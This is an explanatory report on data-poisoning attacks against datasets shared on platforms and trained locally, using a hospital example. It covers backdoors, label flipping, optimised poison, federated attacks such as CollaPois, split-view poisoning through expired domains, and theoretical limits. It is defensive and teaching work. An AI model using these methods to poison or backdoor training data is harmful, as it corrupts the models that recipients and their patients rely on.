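# Poisoning attacks through shared datasets when the recipient trains the model locally

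## Who shares data, who trains, and who can attack

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds it many examples, each an input paired with the right answer (the label), and adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs mostly match the labels. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without direct access to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language systems.

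A platform where users share datasets gives an attacker an easy way to poison training data. A contributor assembles and labels records, then uploads them as a dataset. The platform stores the dataset and provides a copy to anyone who requests it. The recipient downloads datasets from several contributors, merges them into one training set, chooses a model and a training program, and trains on their own machine. The recipient then uses the model privately or publishes it. Contributors take no part in anything after the download, which limits an attacker considerably.

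*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by how much of this process the victim has outsourced. Someone who takes only a dataset from outside keeps control of the model, the training schedule and the way inputs reach the finished model. Someone who rents an outside training service also gives up control of the training, and someone who downloads a finished model gives up nearly all control. The recipient on a sharing platform is in the first situation, with the most control. An attack that needs only the data could occur in all three situations, while a defence that works for a victim with little control is also available to a recipient with full control, so defences carry over to local training more readily than attacks do.

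Recipients often do not train from scratch. In the practitioner survey reported in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune, or further train, a third party's model. These recipients can be attacked through that model as well as through the shared datasets, and checking the datasets will not remove any poisoning already in the model.

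### A hospital with ten datasets

For example, a hospital might want a model that predicts from a patient's record whether they have a certain disease. It downloads ten datasets, each with 2,000 labelled records from a different contributor, and merges them into a training set of 20,000. It also keeps 500 of its own records, checked by its doctors, as a reference set, which is a small dataset that the recipient trusts and keeps apart from the contributions. The ten-way split follows *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019), which divided 20,000 personal or credit-card records among ten parties, though those parties trained through a central server. The figure of 500 is a guess at how many records busy clinical staff could check by hand.

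The m contributed datasets are D₁, …, Dₘ, and the merged training set is D = D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ. Merging keeps duplicates, so |D|, the number of records in D, is the sum of the |Dᵢ|. A training procedure T takes D and returns the model f = T(D). T covers every choice the recipient makes, including the model's architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the number of passes through the data, and any cleaning beforehand. R is the reference set. In the hospital example, m = 10, |Dᵢ| = 2,000 for each i, |D| = 20,000, and |R| = 500.

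An attacker who controls dataset i chooses only Dᵢ in f = T(D). *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides the roles the same way, describing poisoning as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the victim finds the parameters that minimise the loss on the poisoned and clean records together. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the poisoned records that produce the model best suited to the attacker's goal. The attacker has to guess T and may guess wrong. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018), the adversary controls k of the m data providers. Setting k = 1 gives a lone attacker, and a larger k covers collusion.

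### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is an attacker with a legitimate account and the right to contribute data. An outsider has no such right and must get poisoned records in some other way, such as by breaking into a contributor's account or leaving corrupted material on the web for an honest contributor to collect. Goldblum and colleagues call the web route passive manipulation, as opposed to sending corrupted samples directly to whoever compiles the data. The recipient may not be able to tell the difference, because an honest contributor who scraped a poisoned page delivers the same bad records as a dishonest one. Checking the records can catch both cases, but checking the contributor's reputation will miss the honest contributor who passed on poisoned data.

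Papers use the term "insider" differently. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, count the central server as an insider and users of the finished model as outsiders. By that definition, the platform's operator would be an insider able to alter all ten of the hospital's datasets at once. Hayes and Ohrimenko assume an honest server, and the hospital likewise assumes that the operator delivers exactly what the contributors uploaded.

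Insiders matter because getting access to training data is often the hard part of poisoning, and a sharing platform gives contributors that access. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* presents evidence that attackers often cannot reach training data directly, which leaves public data sources as a route. A contributor needs no exploit, because an ordinary account already allows uploads.

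The insider controls every input and label in one dataset, as well as the number of records. An insider who uploads 8,000 records instead of 2,000 raises their share of the hospital's training set from 10% to about 31%, unless the hospital caps how much it takes from any one contributor. The insider does not control the other nine datasets, the training code or the hospital's machine. Of the attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list, the insider has control over training data, including labels, but not over the model's parameters or the source code. Whether the insider can also query the model or tamper with its inputs depends on how the hospital uses the model after training.

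How much an attacker knows is separate from how much it controls. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's setting, the parties never see one another's data. On an open platform, the insider may be able to download the other nine datasets like anyone else and tailor poisoned records to them. The insider still wouldn't know for certain which datasets the hospital will pick or how it will train the model.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a threat model close to the hospital's situation. The attacker can alter a dataset freely before releasing it but has no access to the victim's architecture or loss function. The defender controls the training but has no other data. The hospital is better off than this defender because a lone insider holds only a tenth of its training data, and the hospital also has 500 checked records to test against.

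### What the attacker is after

A poisoned record is a training example that an attacker has chosen or altered to change what the model learns. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning methods by whether the attacker changes only the label, only the input, or both.

A degrading attack aims to raise the model's error, either overall or on one class or group, such as the hospital's patients over eighty. Vassilev and colleagues call the overall version "availability poisoning" because a bad enough model is unusable. They reserve "targeted poisoning" for attempts to change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs.

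A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. In the textbook case, the trigger is a small patch in the corner of an image. The model returns the attacker's chosen label when the patch is present and otherwise works normally.

A backdoor takes effect only when its trigger appears in an input to the model in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time. The hospital's inputs come from its own patients, so an insider would need an accomplice who can reach those inputs, a published model to which anyone can submit a record, or a trigger that occurs naturally. Hayes and Ohrimenko studied naturally occurring triggers. Their attacker ties an ordinary attribute, such as being a single man, to a label,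 such as credit-card default, and ordinary customers then set off the behaviour. They reserve the word "backdoor" for attacks with specially crafted inputs, but the behaviour still depends on a pattern the attacker chose, and this version is arguably more worrying for a hospital.

Clean-label poisoning uses poisoned records whose labels look correct. Researchers usually treat the clean label as a constraint on the attacker. Lyu and colleagues assume that some process certifies that each record belongs to its class, and Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware files that attackers submit and antivirus tools label. On a sharing platform, contributors write their own labels, so an attacker would use correct labels to avoid detection. A doctor looking through the hospital's download might well notice a plainly healthy patient labelled "ill", but would probably miss a correctly labelled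 record with slightly shifted measurements. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs (or, in a targeted attack, of targeted inputs) on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Both are high when a backdoor succeeds. The hospital could therefore test a compromised model on its 500 reference records and find excellent clean accuracy, but learn nothing about a trigger that none of those records contains.

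An attack success rate also needs a baseline. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's credit-card experiment, a model trained with no contaminated records already predicted default for 11% of the single men, so the attack accounts only for the excess over 11%.

The poisoning rate is the share of records that are poisoned, measured either in one contributor's dataset or in the merged training set. Confusing the two makes attacks look much stronger or weaker than they are. If Pᵢ is the set of poisoned records in Dᵢ, the rate within that dataset is |Pᵢ| / |Dᵢ|, and the rate in the merged training set is (|P₁| + … + |Pₘ|) / |D|. If one of the hospital's contributors poisons 100 records, that is 5% of the contributor's dataset but 0.5% of the hospital's training set. The rate within a single dataset matters to someone who inspects it before merging. The merged rate is the right one to compare with most published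 experiments, and Li and colleagues define the term this way.

An insider who is one of ten contributors and poisons all 2,000 of their records reaches 10% of the merged set. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* estimates that an attack that alters even 5% of the training data might affect 20.4% of the participants' models, and papers that assume less than 3% are exceptions. The insider can therefore alter a larger share of the data than many real attackers could, and enough to match the assumptions of a fair number of laboratory attacks.

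### Pooled servers and federated learning

Some of the closest evidence comes from training on a server that pools data. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's version, the parties send their records to a trusted server, which trains one model on the union and releases it to a party only if it beats a model trained on that party's data alone. *Data Station* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar but general system, in which owners deposit their data, users send their computations to it, and no data or results leave without the owners' permission. Training is T(D) both on the server and at the hospital, so poisoned records should affect the model in the same way in both places, given the same data and procedure. But the hospital can open all 20,000 of its own copies, compare contributors, drop a dataset and train again, while parties to a pooled server typically cannot look at one another's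 records.

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to participants, who each train it on their own records and return an update, a set of changes to the parameters. The server combines the updates and begins another round. A malicious participant controls the update as well as the data behind it, sees the shared model as it develops, and may take part in many rounds. Lyu and colleagues review work in which tampering with the update directly, known as model poisoning, was much more effective than poisoning the data. A contributor who supplies only a file of records cannot do this. Federated experiments in which participants poison only their local data are therefore some guide to the hospital's risk, but those in which participants tamper with updates will tend to overstate it. The hospital also cannot use defences that screen updates, because it never receives any.

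## What contributors can influence, and why it stops when local training starts

The hospital's ten contributors finish their work when they upload their datasets, before any training begins. The hospital then chooses which datasets to merge, how to clean them and which architecture to train. It also sets a random seed (a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the records) and decides when to stop training. An attacker among the contributors therefore has to choose the poisoned records without seeing any of those decisions.

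### Committing first

With T again standing for the hospital's training procedure, let D₋ᵢ be the datasets the hospital merges with the attacker's Dᵢ, s the random seed, and H(f) the harm that model f does by the attacker's own measure, such as extra errors on patients over eighty. The attacker's problem is then

max over Dᵢ of E[ H( T(Dᵢ ∪ D₋ᵢ, s) ) ],

where the expectation E averages over the attacker's guesses about T, D₋ᵢ and s. An attacker who could see all three before choosing would instead achieve

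E[ max over Dᵢ of H( T(Dᵢ ∪ D₋ᵢ, s) ) ].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because a dataset tailored to each situation does at least as much harm there as one dataset chosen for all of them. The difference is how much harm the attacker gives up by having to choose the dataset first.

As a made-up example, suppose the attacker thinks the hospital is equally likely to train a logistic regression (a simple model that weights the inputs and adds them up) or a neural network. Records tailored to the regression raise its error by 10 percentage points but raise the network's by only 1, and records tailored to the network do the reverse. The attacker can expect to add 5.5 points of error with either set, but could add 10 if they knew the hospital's choice in advance. If the attacker also thinks there is only a 30% chance that the hospital will download their dataset, the expected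 damage falls from 5.5 to 1.65 points.

The hospital can also look at the records before it chooses a cleaning rule, so T may depend on what the attacker sent. A more aggressive poison does more harm if it gets through, but the hospital is more likely to notice and delete it.

An attacker who has downloaded the other nine datasets can recover some of this loss by training several plausible models and judging candidate records by their average effect across them. This estimates the expectation above, but the estimate is only as good as the attacker's guesses about the hospital.

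Once training starts, the program repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. Each poisoned record contributes to the gradient every time the program reaches it, typically once per pass through the data. The records therefore keep affecting the model until training ends, and their effect changes as the parameters change. But the attacker can no longer adjust the attack. They can't see the gradients or parameters, can't replace records that turn out to have no effect, and may never learn that the attack failed.

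### What changes in a federated round

A participant in federated learning can base each update on the current shared model. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, describe an attack called CollaPois that depends on this. The attacker trains a backdoored model X in advance and gives it to every participant under their control. In round t, each of these participants sends the update

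ψ (X − θᵗ),

where θᵗ is the current shared model and ψ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the experiments, that makes the updates harder to recognise. Every such update pulls the shared model towards X from wherever it happens to be. A contributor to the hospital could train an X at home too, but has no θᵗ to subtract and nowhere to send the result.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes the counter-gradient attack. The attacker compares the last two versions of the shared model to estimate what everyone else sent, then sends the gradient that best cancels those contributions and moves the model towards a chosen target. The attacker adjusts its gradient every round, which a contributor who uploads once cannot do.

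*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, an early study by Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), measured how much the timing of poisoning matters. They divided two image collections, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), among 50 participants and trained for 200 rounds, with the server picking five participants each round. By default, 10% of the participants were malicious. These participants relabelled all their images of one class as another, such as dogs as cats, and otherwise followed the rules. The researchers tracked recall on the attacked class, the share of its test images that the model still recognised.

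When the malicious participants took part only before round 75, recall dipped and then recovered, and the final models did about as well as unpoisoned ones, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to recover. When the malicious participants joined only from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply from round to round, and in one CIFAR-10 experiment it finished about 10% lower than without poisoning. If the last round included at least one malicious participant, final recall was on average 12.08 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. In the worst case, where the attackers labelled coats as shirts, the model recognised 51.5% of coats instead of 89.6%. Attackers could reduce recall by more than 20% by making their devices available more often in late rounds.

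The hospital's program uses the poisoned records in every training pass, including the last, so its model won't necessarily recover just because the contributors act early. In these experiments, "early" means early in training. To get a recovery like the one Tolpegin and colleagues observed, the hospital would have to drop the bad dataset partway through training and continue with the rest.

The hospital does avoid the risk that an attacker is selected for the final round. If a server picks five of 50 participants at random and five of the 50 are malicious, about 42% of final rounds will include at least one attacker, and each attacker selected will account for a fifth of that round's average. If one of the hospital's contributors poisons all 2,000 of their records, a shuffled batch of 100 from the merged 20,000 will contain about ten of them throughout training. The attackers in the 2020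 experiments never adapted their labels to the current model, so the results show the effect of timing alone.

CollaPois combines timing with adaptation. Lai and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters spread across 3,400 participants, with 1% of them compromised. The attack success rate fell by only 1% after 40 rounds, compared with 40% for model replacement, an older attack in which a participant tries to overwrite the shared model, sometimes in a single round. They attribute the difference to CollaPois's steady pull towards X, which leaves the model in a region that honest updates don't easily move it from.

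That 1% is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. In the published algorithm, compromised participants send malicious updates whenever the server selects them, through the last round, so the backdoor may have survived partly because the attackers kept renewing it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the hospital would want to know, which is how long a backdoor lasts under further training on clean records once the attacker has gone.

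### Are attackers weaker if they can only supply data?

The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) argues that tampering with updates is at least as powerful as poisoning data, because a federated participant who can tamper with updates can also train on poisoned data and send the result. Experiments by Lai and colleagues are consistent with this. On a collection of tweets, the CollaPois attack had a success rate 25.56% higher than that of its best rival, in which compromised participants trained on poisoned data.

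Farhadkhani and colleagues nevertheless prove that the two kinds of attack are equivalent under certain conditions. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a model θₙ and a shared model ρ ties the users together. Training minimises

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ),

where Lₙ measures how badly user n's model fits that user's data, and R is a penalty that grows as the user's model moves away from the shared one. The attacker wants ρ to end up at a target model θ†. According to the theorem, a gradient attack that settles down over time can bring ρ to θ† if and only if, for every ε > 0, some dataset the attacker could submit brings ρ to within ε of θ†.

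Converting a gradient attack into a data attack is harder than the reverse and takes two steps. If a gradient attack converges, the attacker ends up sending almost the same gradient every round, and could produce that gradient by reporting one fixed, dishonest model throughout. The attacker can then make the system learn this model by using it to label many inputs and submitting the labeled inputs as data.

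The second step relies on an assumption called local PAC* learning, which says that any user who supplies enough data consistent with some model will, with high probability, get that model back, whatever fixed datasets the other users supply. The theorem also assumes a constant step size, one of a few standard penalties R, and convex losses. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate, higher low point where training could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally do not.

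The hospital doesn't meet all of these conditions. It trains a single model, so two contributors whose data point to different models can't both get the one they want. However, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite earlier work by Suya and colleagues in which an attacker steers a convex model to almost any target by adding records to one pooled training set, and a hospital that trains a logistic regression is in much the same position. Convexity also removes much of the attacker's uncertainty. With a standard penalty on large parameters, a logistic regression trained to convergence reaches the same parameters whatever the random seed. An attacker who has the other nine datasets and guesses the settings correctly could therefore compute the hospital's model independently.

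Even with a proof that a suitable dataset exists, a contributor still has to find it. In the paper's main experiment, the attacker first ran the counter-gradient attack, watching the shared model in every round, to learn which gradient would hold the model at the target. The attacker then constructed the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 2,000 poisoned points were enough to make the model label each digit as the next one up. Ten honest users contributed 60,000 points, so the poisoning rate was about 3.3%.

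However, some of those 2,000 points weren't valid images, because they had pixel values outside the permitted range. A version with valid pixel values needed around 100,000 points, in a test with only two honest users. A range check would catch the first version, and a cap of 2,000 records per contributor would rule out the second.

For neural networks, the equivalence holds only for the last layer, and only if the earlier layers are already trained and frozen. Recipients who fine-tune just the last layer of someone else's model are close to this case. But when Farhadkhani and colleagues tried the attack on CIFAR-10, they supplied the vectors of numbers that feed into the last layer, whereas a contributor would have to find images that produce those vectors.

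*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes an attack on neural networks trained in full. At every training step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient for the current weights, searches for images whose gradient is close to it, and adds them to the batch. On CIFAR-10, with plain gradient descent and 1% poisoned images, three of four runs diverged, meaning training broke down.

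The same method slowed training with Adam but couldn't ruin the model. Adam is a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) that rescales each step. With 20% poisoned images, the model took 22 passes through the data to reach its best validation accuracy, up from 4, and that accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1%. When the attacker could send gradients directly, making 1% of them malicious reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, with either optimiser. Poisoned data was a weaker attack than malicious gradients, even when the attacker could see all the weights. Whether poisoned data made the model collapse depended on the optimiser, which a recipient picks after contributors have committed their data.

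A contributor on a sharing platform has far fewer opportunities than this attacker, who made new images at every step. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks on neural networks that inserted poison only once had reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. They suspected that the number of interactions explained much of the difference between the two kinds of attack, and their results support that. When the recipient trains a neural network, limiting contributors to one turn probably protects better against total collapse than limiting them to sending data.

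Backdoors and attacks on a few chosen inputs lose much less effectiveness when the attacker has to act before training starts. They need the model to learn an association in the records, which a wide range of training procedures will do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite work in which poisoning 0.001% of an uncurated dataset was enough for some attacks of this kind. Bouaziz and colleagues also cite a targeted attack by Geiping and colleagues that worked without knowledge of the victim's model. Training the model after receiving the data therefore probably won't protect the hospital from these attacks.

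### When contributors get another turn

The poisoned records' effect stays in the model's weights after the contributor's influence ends, and deleting the dataset after training doesn't remove it. Anyone who copies or fine-tunes the model starts from those weights, and an attacker who can influence the model's inputs may be able to use a trigger years after the upload.

A contributor can also regain influence over later training, most simply by releasing an update to the dataset. If the hospital trains on version 1 and later downloads version 2, the new version may contain poisoned examples even if a careful check of version 1 found none. The hospital can avoid this risk by staying with a fixed version.

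Some large image datasets consist only of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every recipient downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address can therefore replace the image after the dataset's compiler has checked it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning and show that it is cheap, because anyone can buy a domain name once it expires. They looked up the domains in ten datasets during 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets tended to be more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired.

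An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list. But the attacker doesn't need an account on the platform, and can change the images until the recipient downloads them, which may be long after the honest contributor uploaded the list. The download normally happens before training, so the attacker still has to choose the images without seeing the model's weights. If the training program fetched the images again on every pass, the attacker could change them during training.

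Some curators build datasets by taking snapshots of a website at regular intervals, and each snapshot gives attackers another chance. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict to the minute when Wikipedia's snapshot process would reach a given article. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot even after they correct the live page.

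Periodic retraining can also give contributors new chances to influence the model. If the hospital retrains every three months on the latest version of each dataset, every contributor gets four chances a year, which resembles federated learning with very long rounds. Contributors get no new chance if the hospital retrains on the same stored files. If the hospital removes a bad dataset but continues training from the old weights, the model may keep some of the damage. Retraining from scratch without that dataset avoids this.

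Extra turns help an attacker much more if the attacker can see how earlier ones went, because they can then keep what worked and discard what failed. Even without feedback, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each retraining gave the attacker an independent 20% chance of success, five retrainings would give a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

The hospital could provide that feedback without meaning to. If it publishes a description of its architecture and its accuracy, contributors will have fewer possibilities to consider when guessing T. If it puts the model online, they can test whether a backdoor works. Publishing the weights reveals the most, because an attacker can then compute gradients on them, as in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments. The hospital's attacker could do this only for the finished model. None of this changes a model that the hospital has already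 trained, but it could help the same people poison the next one if they contribute to it.

How much an attacker could do with two or three informed turns is an open question. Bouaziz and colleagues leave the case where attackers have a limited number of turns to future work, and the federated experiments allow dozens or hundreds of rounds.

### Malicious code

Everything so far assumes that the downloaded files contain only data. Some datasets come with a loading script, or in a file format that can run code when opened, and an attacker could hide malicious code there. Such code attacks the hospital's computer and doesn't depend on the model learning anything. It could run before training begins, copy patient records, or send the weights to the attacker during training, which would give the attacker access that a contributor normally lacks.

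Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have bought expired domains to spread malware through software that websites still load from them. Split-view poisoning uses such a domain only to change training images. The hospital can guard against malicious code with ordinary computer security, by opening packages in an isolated environment or accepting only formats that cannot run code. Those precautions would not protect it from a plain table in which a contributor has labelled sick patients as healthy.

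## How a poisoned dataset makes the model worse

A contributor who labels sick patients as healthy can change the hospital's model even if the other nine datasets are accurate. The hospital trains one model on all the merged records, so every record influences the result, and a minority of records can shift it if they all influence it in the same direction.

The simplest example is an average. Suppose the honest readings of a blood test average 100, and an insider supplies a tenth of the merged records, all with a reading of 200. The merged average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110. If nothing limits the readings, a single record among 20,000 can also raise the average to 110 with a reading of 200,100. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a similar result for linear and logistic regression without defences. Training converges where the records' gradients add up to zero, so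 an attacker can pick any target model and add one record whose gradient at that model cancels the sum of the honest records' gradients. Rejecting impossible readings prevents this, but the attacker can still exert a weaker pull through many plausible records.

A classifier might call a patient ill if a reading is above a cutoff, set halfway between the average healthy reading and the average ill one. Five healthy patients have readings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and five ill patients have 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The averages are 4 and 10, so the cutoff is 7 and all ten diagnoses are right. An attacker then adds two records with a reading of 12 and the label "healthy". The healthy average rises to 6.3, the cutoff rises to 8.1, and the classifier now calls the ill patient with a reading of 8 healthy. A single added record with a reading of 22 and the same label would have caused the same error.

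Both added records raise the cutoff. If the attacker had instead added a typical ill reading of 10 labelled "healthy" and a typical healthy reading of 4 labelled "ill", the averages would have moved to 5 and 9, and the cutoff would have stayed at 7.

### Flipping labels

Label flipping means changing a record's label while leaving its input alone. Random flips partly cancel out, as in the last example. Let η be the share of labels that an attacker flips at random, and R a rule's error rate on correct labels. The rule disagrees with a record if it is right and the label is wrong, or the reverse, so its rate of disagreement is

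η(1 − R) + (1 − η)R = η + (1 − 2η)R.

If the flip rate η is below one half, the rule with the lowest true error still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels. With 10% of labels flipped, rules with true errors of 5% and 15% disagree with 14% and 22% of the labels. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, so the learner needs more data to tell the rules apart. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a guarantee in which the number of records needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², or 56% more records at 10% flips and 178% more at 20%. The guarantee covers a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements from a finite list that includes the true rule. Logistic regression minimises a different loss, and flipped labels can harm it more.

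Diochnos also shows that when the records are picked at random, an attacker who decides whether to flip each label does no extra harm to such a learner. The extra harm comes from choosing which records to flip. In one of Diochnos's examples, the attacker flips just over half the labels in a chosen region and the learner gets the whole region wrong, so its error is nearly twice the share of flipped labels. An insider on a sharing platform can't rewrite other contributors' labels, so they would have to add more mislabeled records to the region than it has honest ones.

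Mislabelling records from only one class pushes the model's predictions in one direction. Suppose a fifth of patients are ill, or 3,600 of the hospital's 18,000 honest records, and an insider uploads records of 2,000 ordinary ill patients labelled "healthy". For any given measurements, there are now about 56 poisoned records for every 100 honest ill ones. Among patients with a true risk of 65%, every 100 ill records come with 54 honest healthy ones, so the share labelled ill falls to 100/210, or 48%. A model flexible enough to learn these shares would call these patients healthy, along with anyone else whose true risk is between 50% and about 69%.

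Random flipping requires no knowledge of the hospital, and class flipping requires only a choice of class and some realistic records. The attacker doesn't need to guess the model's architecture for either, although the architecture affects how much damage they do. The federated attack by Tolpegin and colleagues that relabelled coats as shirts was also a class flip.

### Choosing records by optimisation

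A more capable attacker searches for the most damaging records. Let P be the poisoned records, C the set of records that would pass as valid, k the most the attacker can supply, and V some test records that resemble the hospital's patients. With ℓ for the loss on one record and L for the average loss on V, the attacker wants to

maximise L(θ*(P); V) over P, with P inside C and |P| ≤ k,

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; z) over all records z in D₋ᵢ and P.

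The second line, the inner problem, is ordinary training, so testing a candidate set exactly means training a model on it. Attackers can use calculus to estimate the effect of a small change without retraining. They work out how changing a poisoned input changes its gradient, how the new gradient shifts the trained parameters, and how that shift changes the loss on V. The middle step uses the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Handling this matrix takes a great deal of computation for a large model, and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the computation needed for the two-level problem as the reason attackers turn to heuristics.

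The attacker can make the model worse without having the hospital's own test records. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), an attacker altered the target values of real records, within a fixed limit, to raise a regression model's error on 100 known validation records. The attack also worked on separate test records. However, the attacker knew the training data and the model's settings, which a contributor would have to guess.

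An attacker who doesn't know the hospital's architecture may optimise the poisoned records for the wrong model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) cites a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which the success of backdoor and targeted attacks varied substantially with architecture and training procedure. Records optimised to reduce the model's accuracy probably have the same weakness, especially against neural networks, where Bouaziz and colleagues found that earlier one-off attacks had reduced accuracy only slightly. Flipped labels should lose less of their effect if the attacker guesses the architecture wrong, because they aren't fitted to a particular model.

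### The worst case

Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that poisoning can cause some damage whatever learning method the victim uses. Diochnos gives a short proof, applied here to the hospital's numbers. Of its 20,000 records, 18,000 are honest and 2,000 come from an insider. One patient in nine has a rare combination of symptoms. These patients are either all ill or all healthy, but the hospital doesn't know which. The honest datasets contain 2,000 such patients with correct labels, and the insider uploads 2,000 more with the opposite label.

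The merged data is now the same in both cases, with 2,000 of these patients labelled ill and 2,000 labelled healthy, so no training procedure can identify the poisoned labels. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help. Whichever label the model predicts for these patients, it will be wrong for 11.1% of patients in one of the two cases.

In general, if b is the malicious share of the merged data and the rare patients make up a share ε of the honest data, the honest and malicious labels for those patients are equal in number when (1 − b)ε = b. This gives ε = b/(1 − b), which is the ratio of malicious records to honest ones. No learner can guarantee an error below this ratio on every distribution of patients. An insider who uploads 8,000 records alongside 18,000 honest ones raises this limit to 44%.

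The limit applies to models that always give the same answer for the same patient. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomised answers can halve it, to about 5.6% for 10% poison. In the example, the model would answer at random for the rare patients and be wrong half the time in either case. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states Kearns and Li's result in a form that matches the lower figure, so published versions of the limit can differ by a factor of two. An attacker who can choose which honest records to replace, such as a dishonest platform operator, is more dangerous. Against that attacker, Blanc gives a limit of 2b for models with fixed answers, or 20% at 10% poison.

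The theorem's learner also doesn't know where each record came from. The hospital does, and can use the contributors' identities to do better.

### Why datasets differ

The Kearns and Li limit describes the best possible learner on the worst possible data, so ordinary training on ordinary data can do better or much worse. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear models, adding three poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, a ratio at which the limit is 3%.

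For logistic regression, the added error depended mostly on the dataset, because the four attacks usually performed about equally well on a given one. The best attack added 1.8 percentage points of error on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, 2.5 points on Adult (census data for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000), 6.8 points on pictures of dogs and fish, and 33.1 points on Enron (emails for training spam filters).

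Suya and colleagues give two main reasons. If the classes are far apart and each is tightly grouped, moving the boundary a little changes few predictions. It also matters how far from the boundary a valid record can lie, because distant records pull harder. They prove that

error after poisoning ≤ clean model's loss on clean data + ε × largest possible loss on a valid record,

where ε is now the number of poisoned records per clean one. The proof compares the poisoned model with the clean one. Training could have kept the clean model, so the poisoned model's total loss can't be higher than the clean model's would be on the same merged data. The error rate is in turn no higher than the loss. On Enron, the gap between the classes was only about 1% of the range open to poisoned records, compared with 27% for the 1s and 7s.

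A model with a high error rate before poisoning isn't necessarily vulnerable to it. Logistic regression got 20.1% of Adult wrong before poisoning, and the attacks added little to that. On Enron, filtering out extreme records helped only somewhat. The error of a support vector machine, another linear classifier, was 28.8% under attack with the filter and 34.8% without it.

The attackers in these tests knew the clean data and the training method, so a contributor would probably do less damage. However, the results are not an upper limit on damage, because a stronger attack may exist. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) points out that an earlier optimisation method didn't certify that its attack was the strongest possible.

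### More parameters, more room for attack

Hoang studied whether larger models are easier to poison even with defences. Hoang's theorem covers linear and logistic regression trained with one of two robust substitutes for the average gradient. One shortens any large gradient before averaging, and the other takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With h honest records, p poisoned records and d parameters, if d ≥ 169h²/p², then with high probability an attacker can choose any model and find p records that make training stop if it reaches that model.

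When a model has many parameters, the gradients of honest records point in nearly unrelated directions, so each one contributes little to the right overall direction. The attacker can make the gradients of all the poisoned records point the same way. Hoang estimates that this makes each poisoned record about √d times as influential as an honest one, where d is the number of parameters. Flipping labels doesn't give the attacker this advantage, because the inputs are still ordinary.

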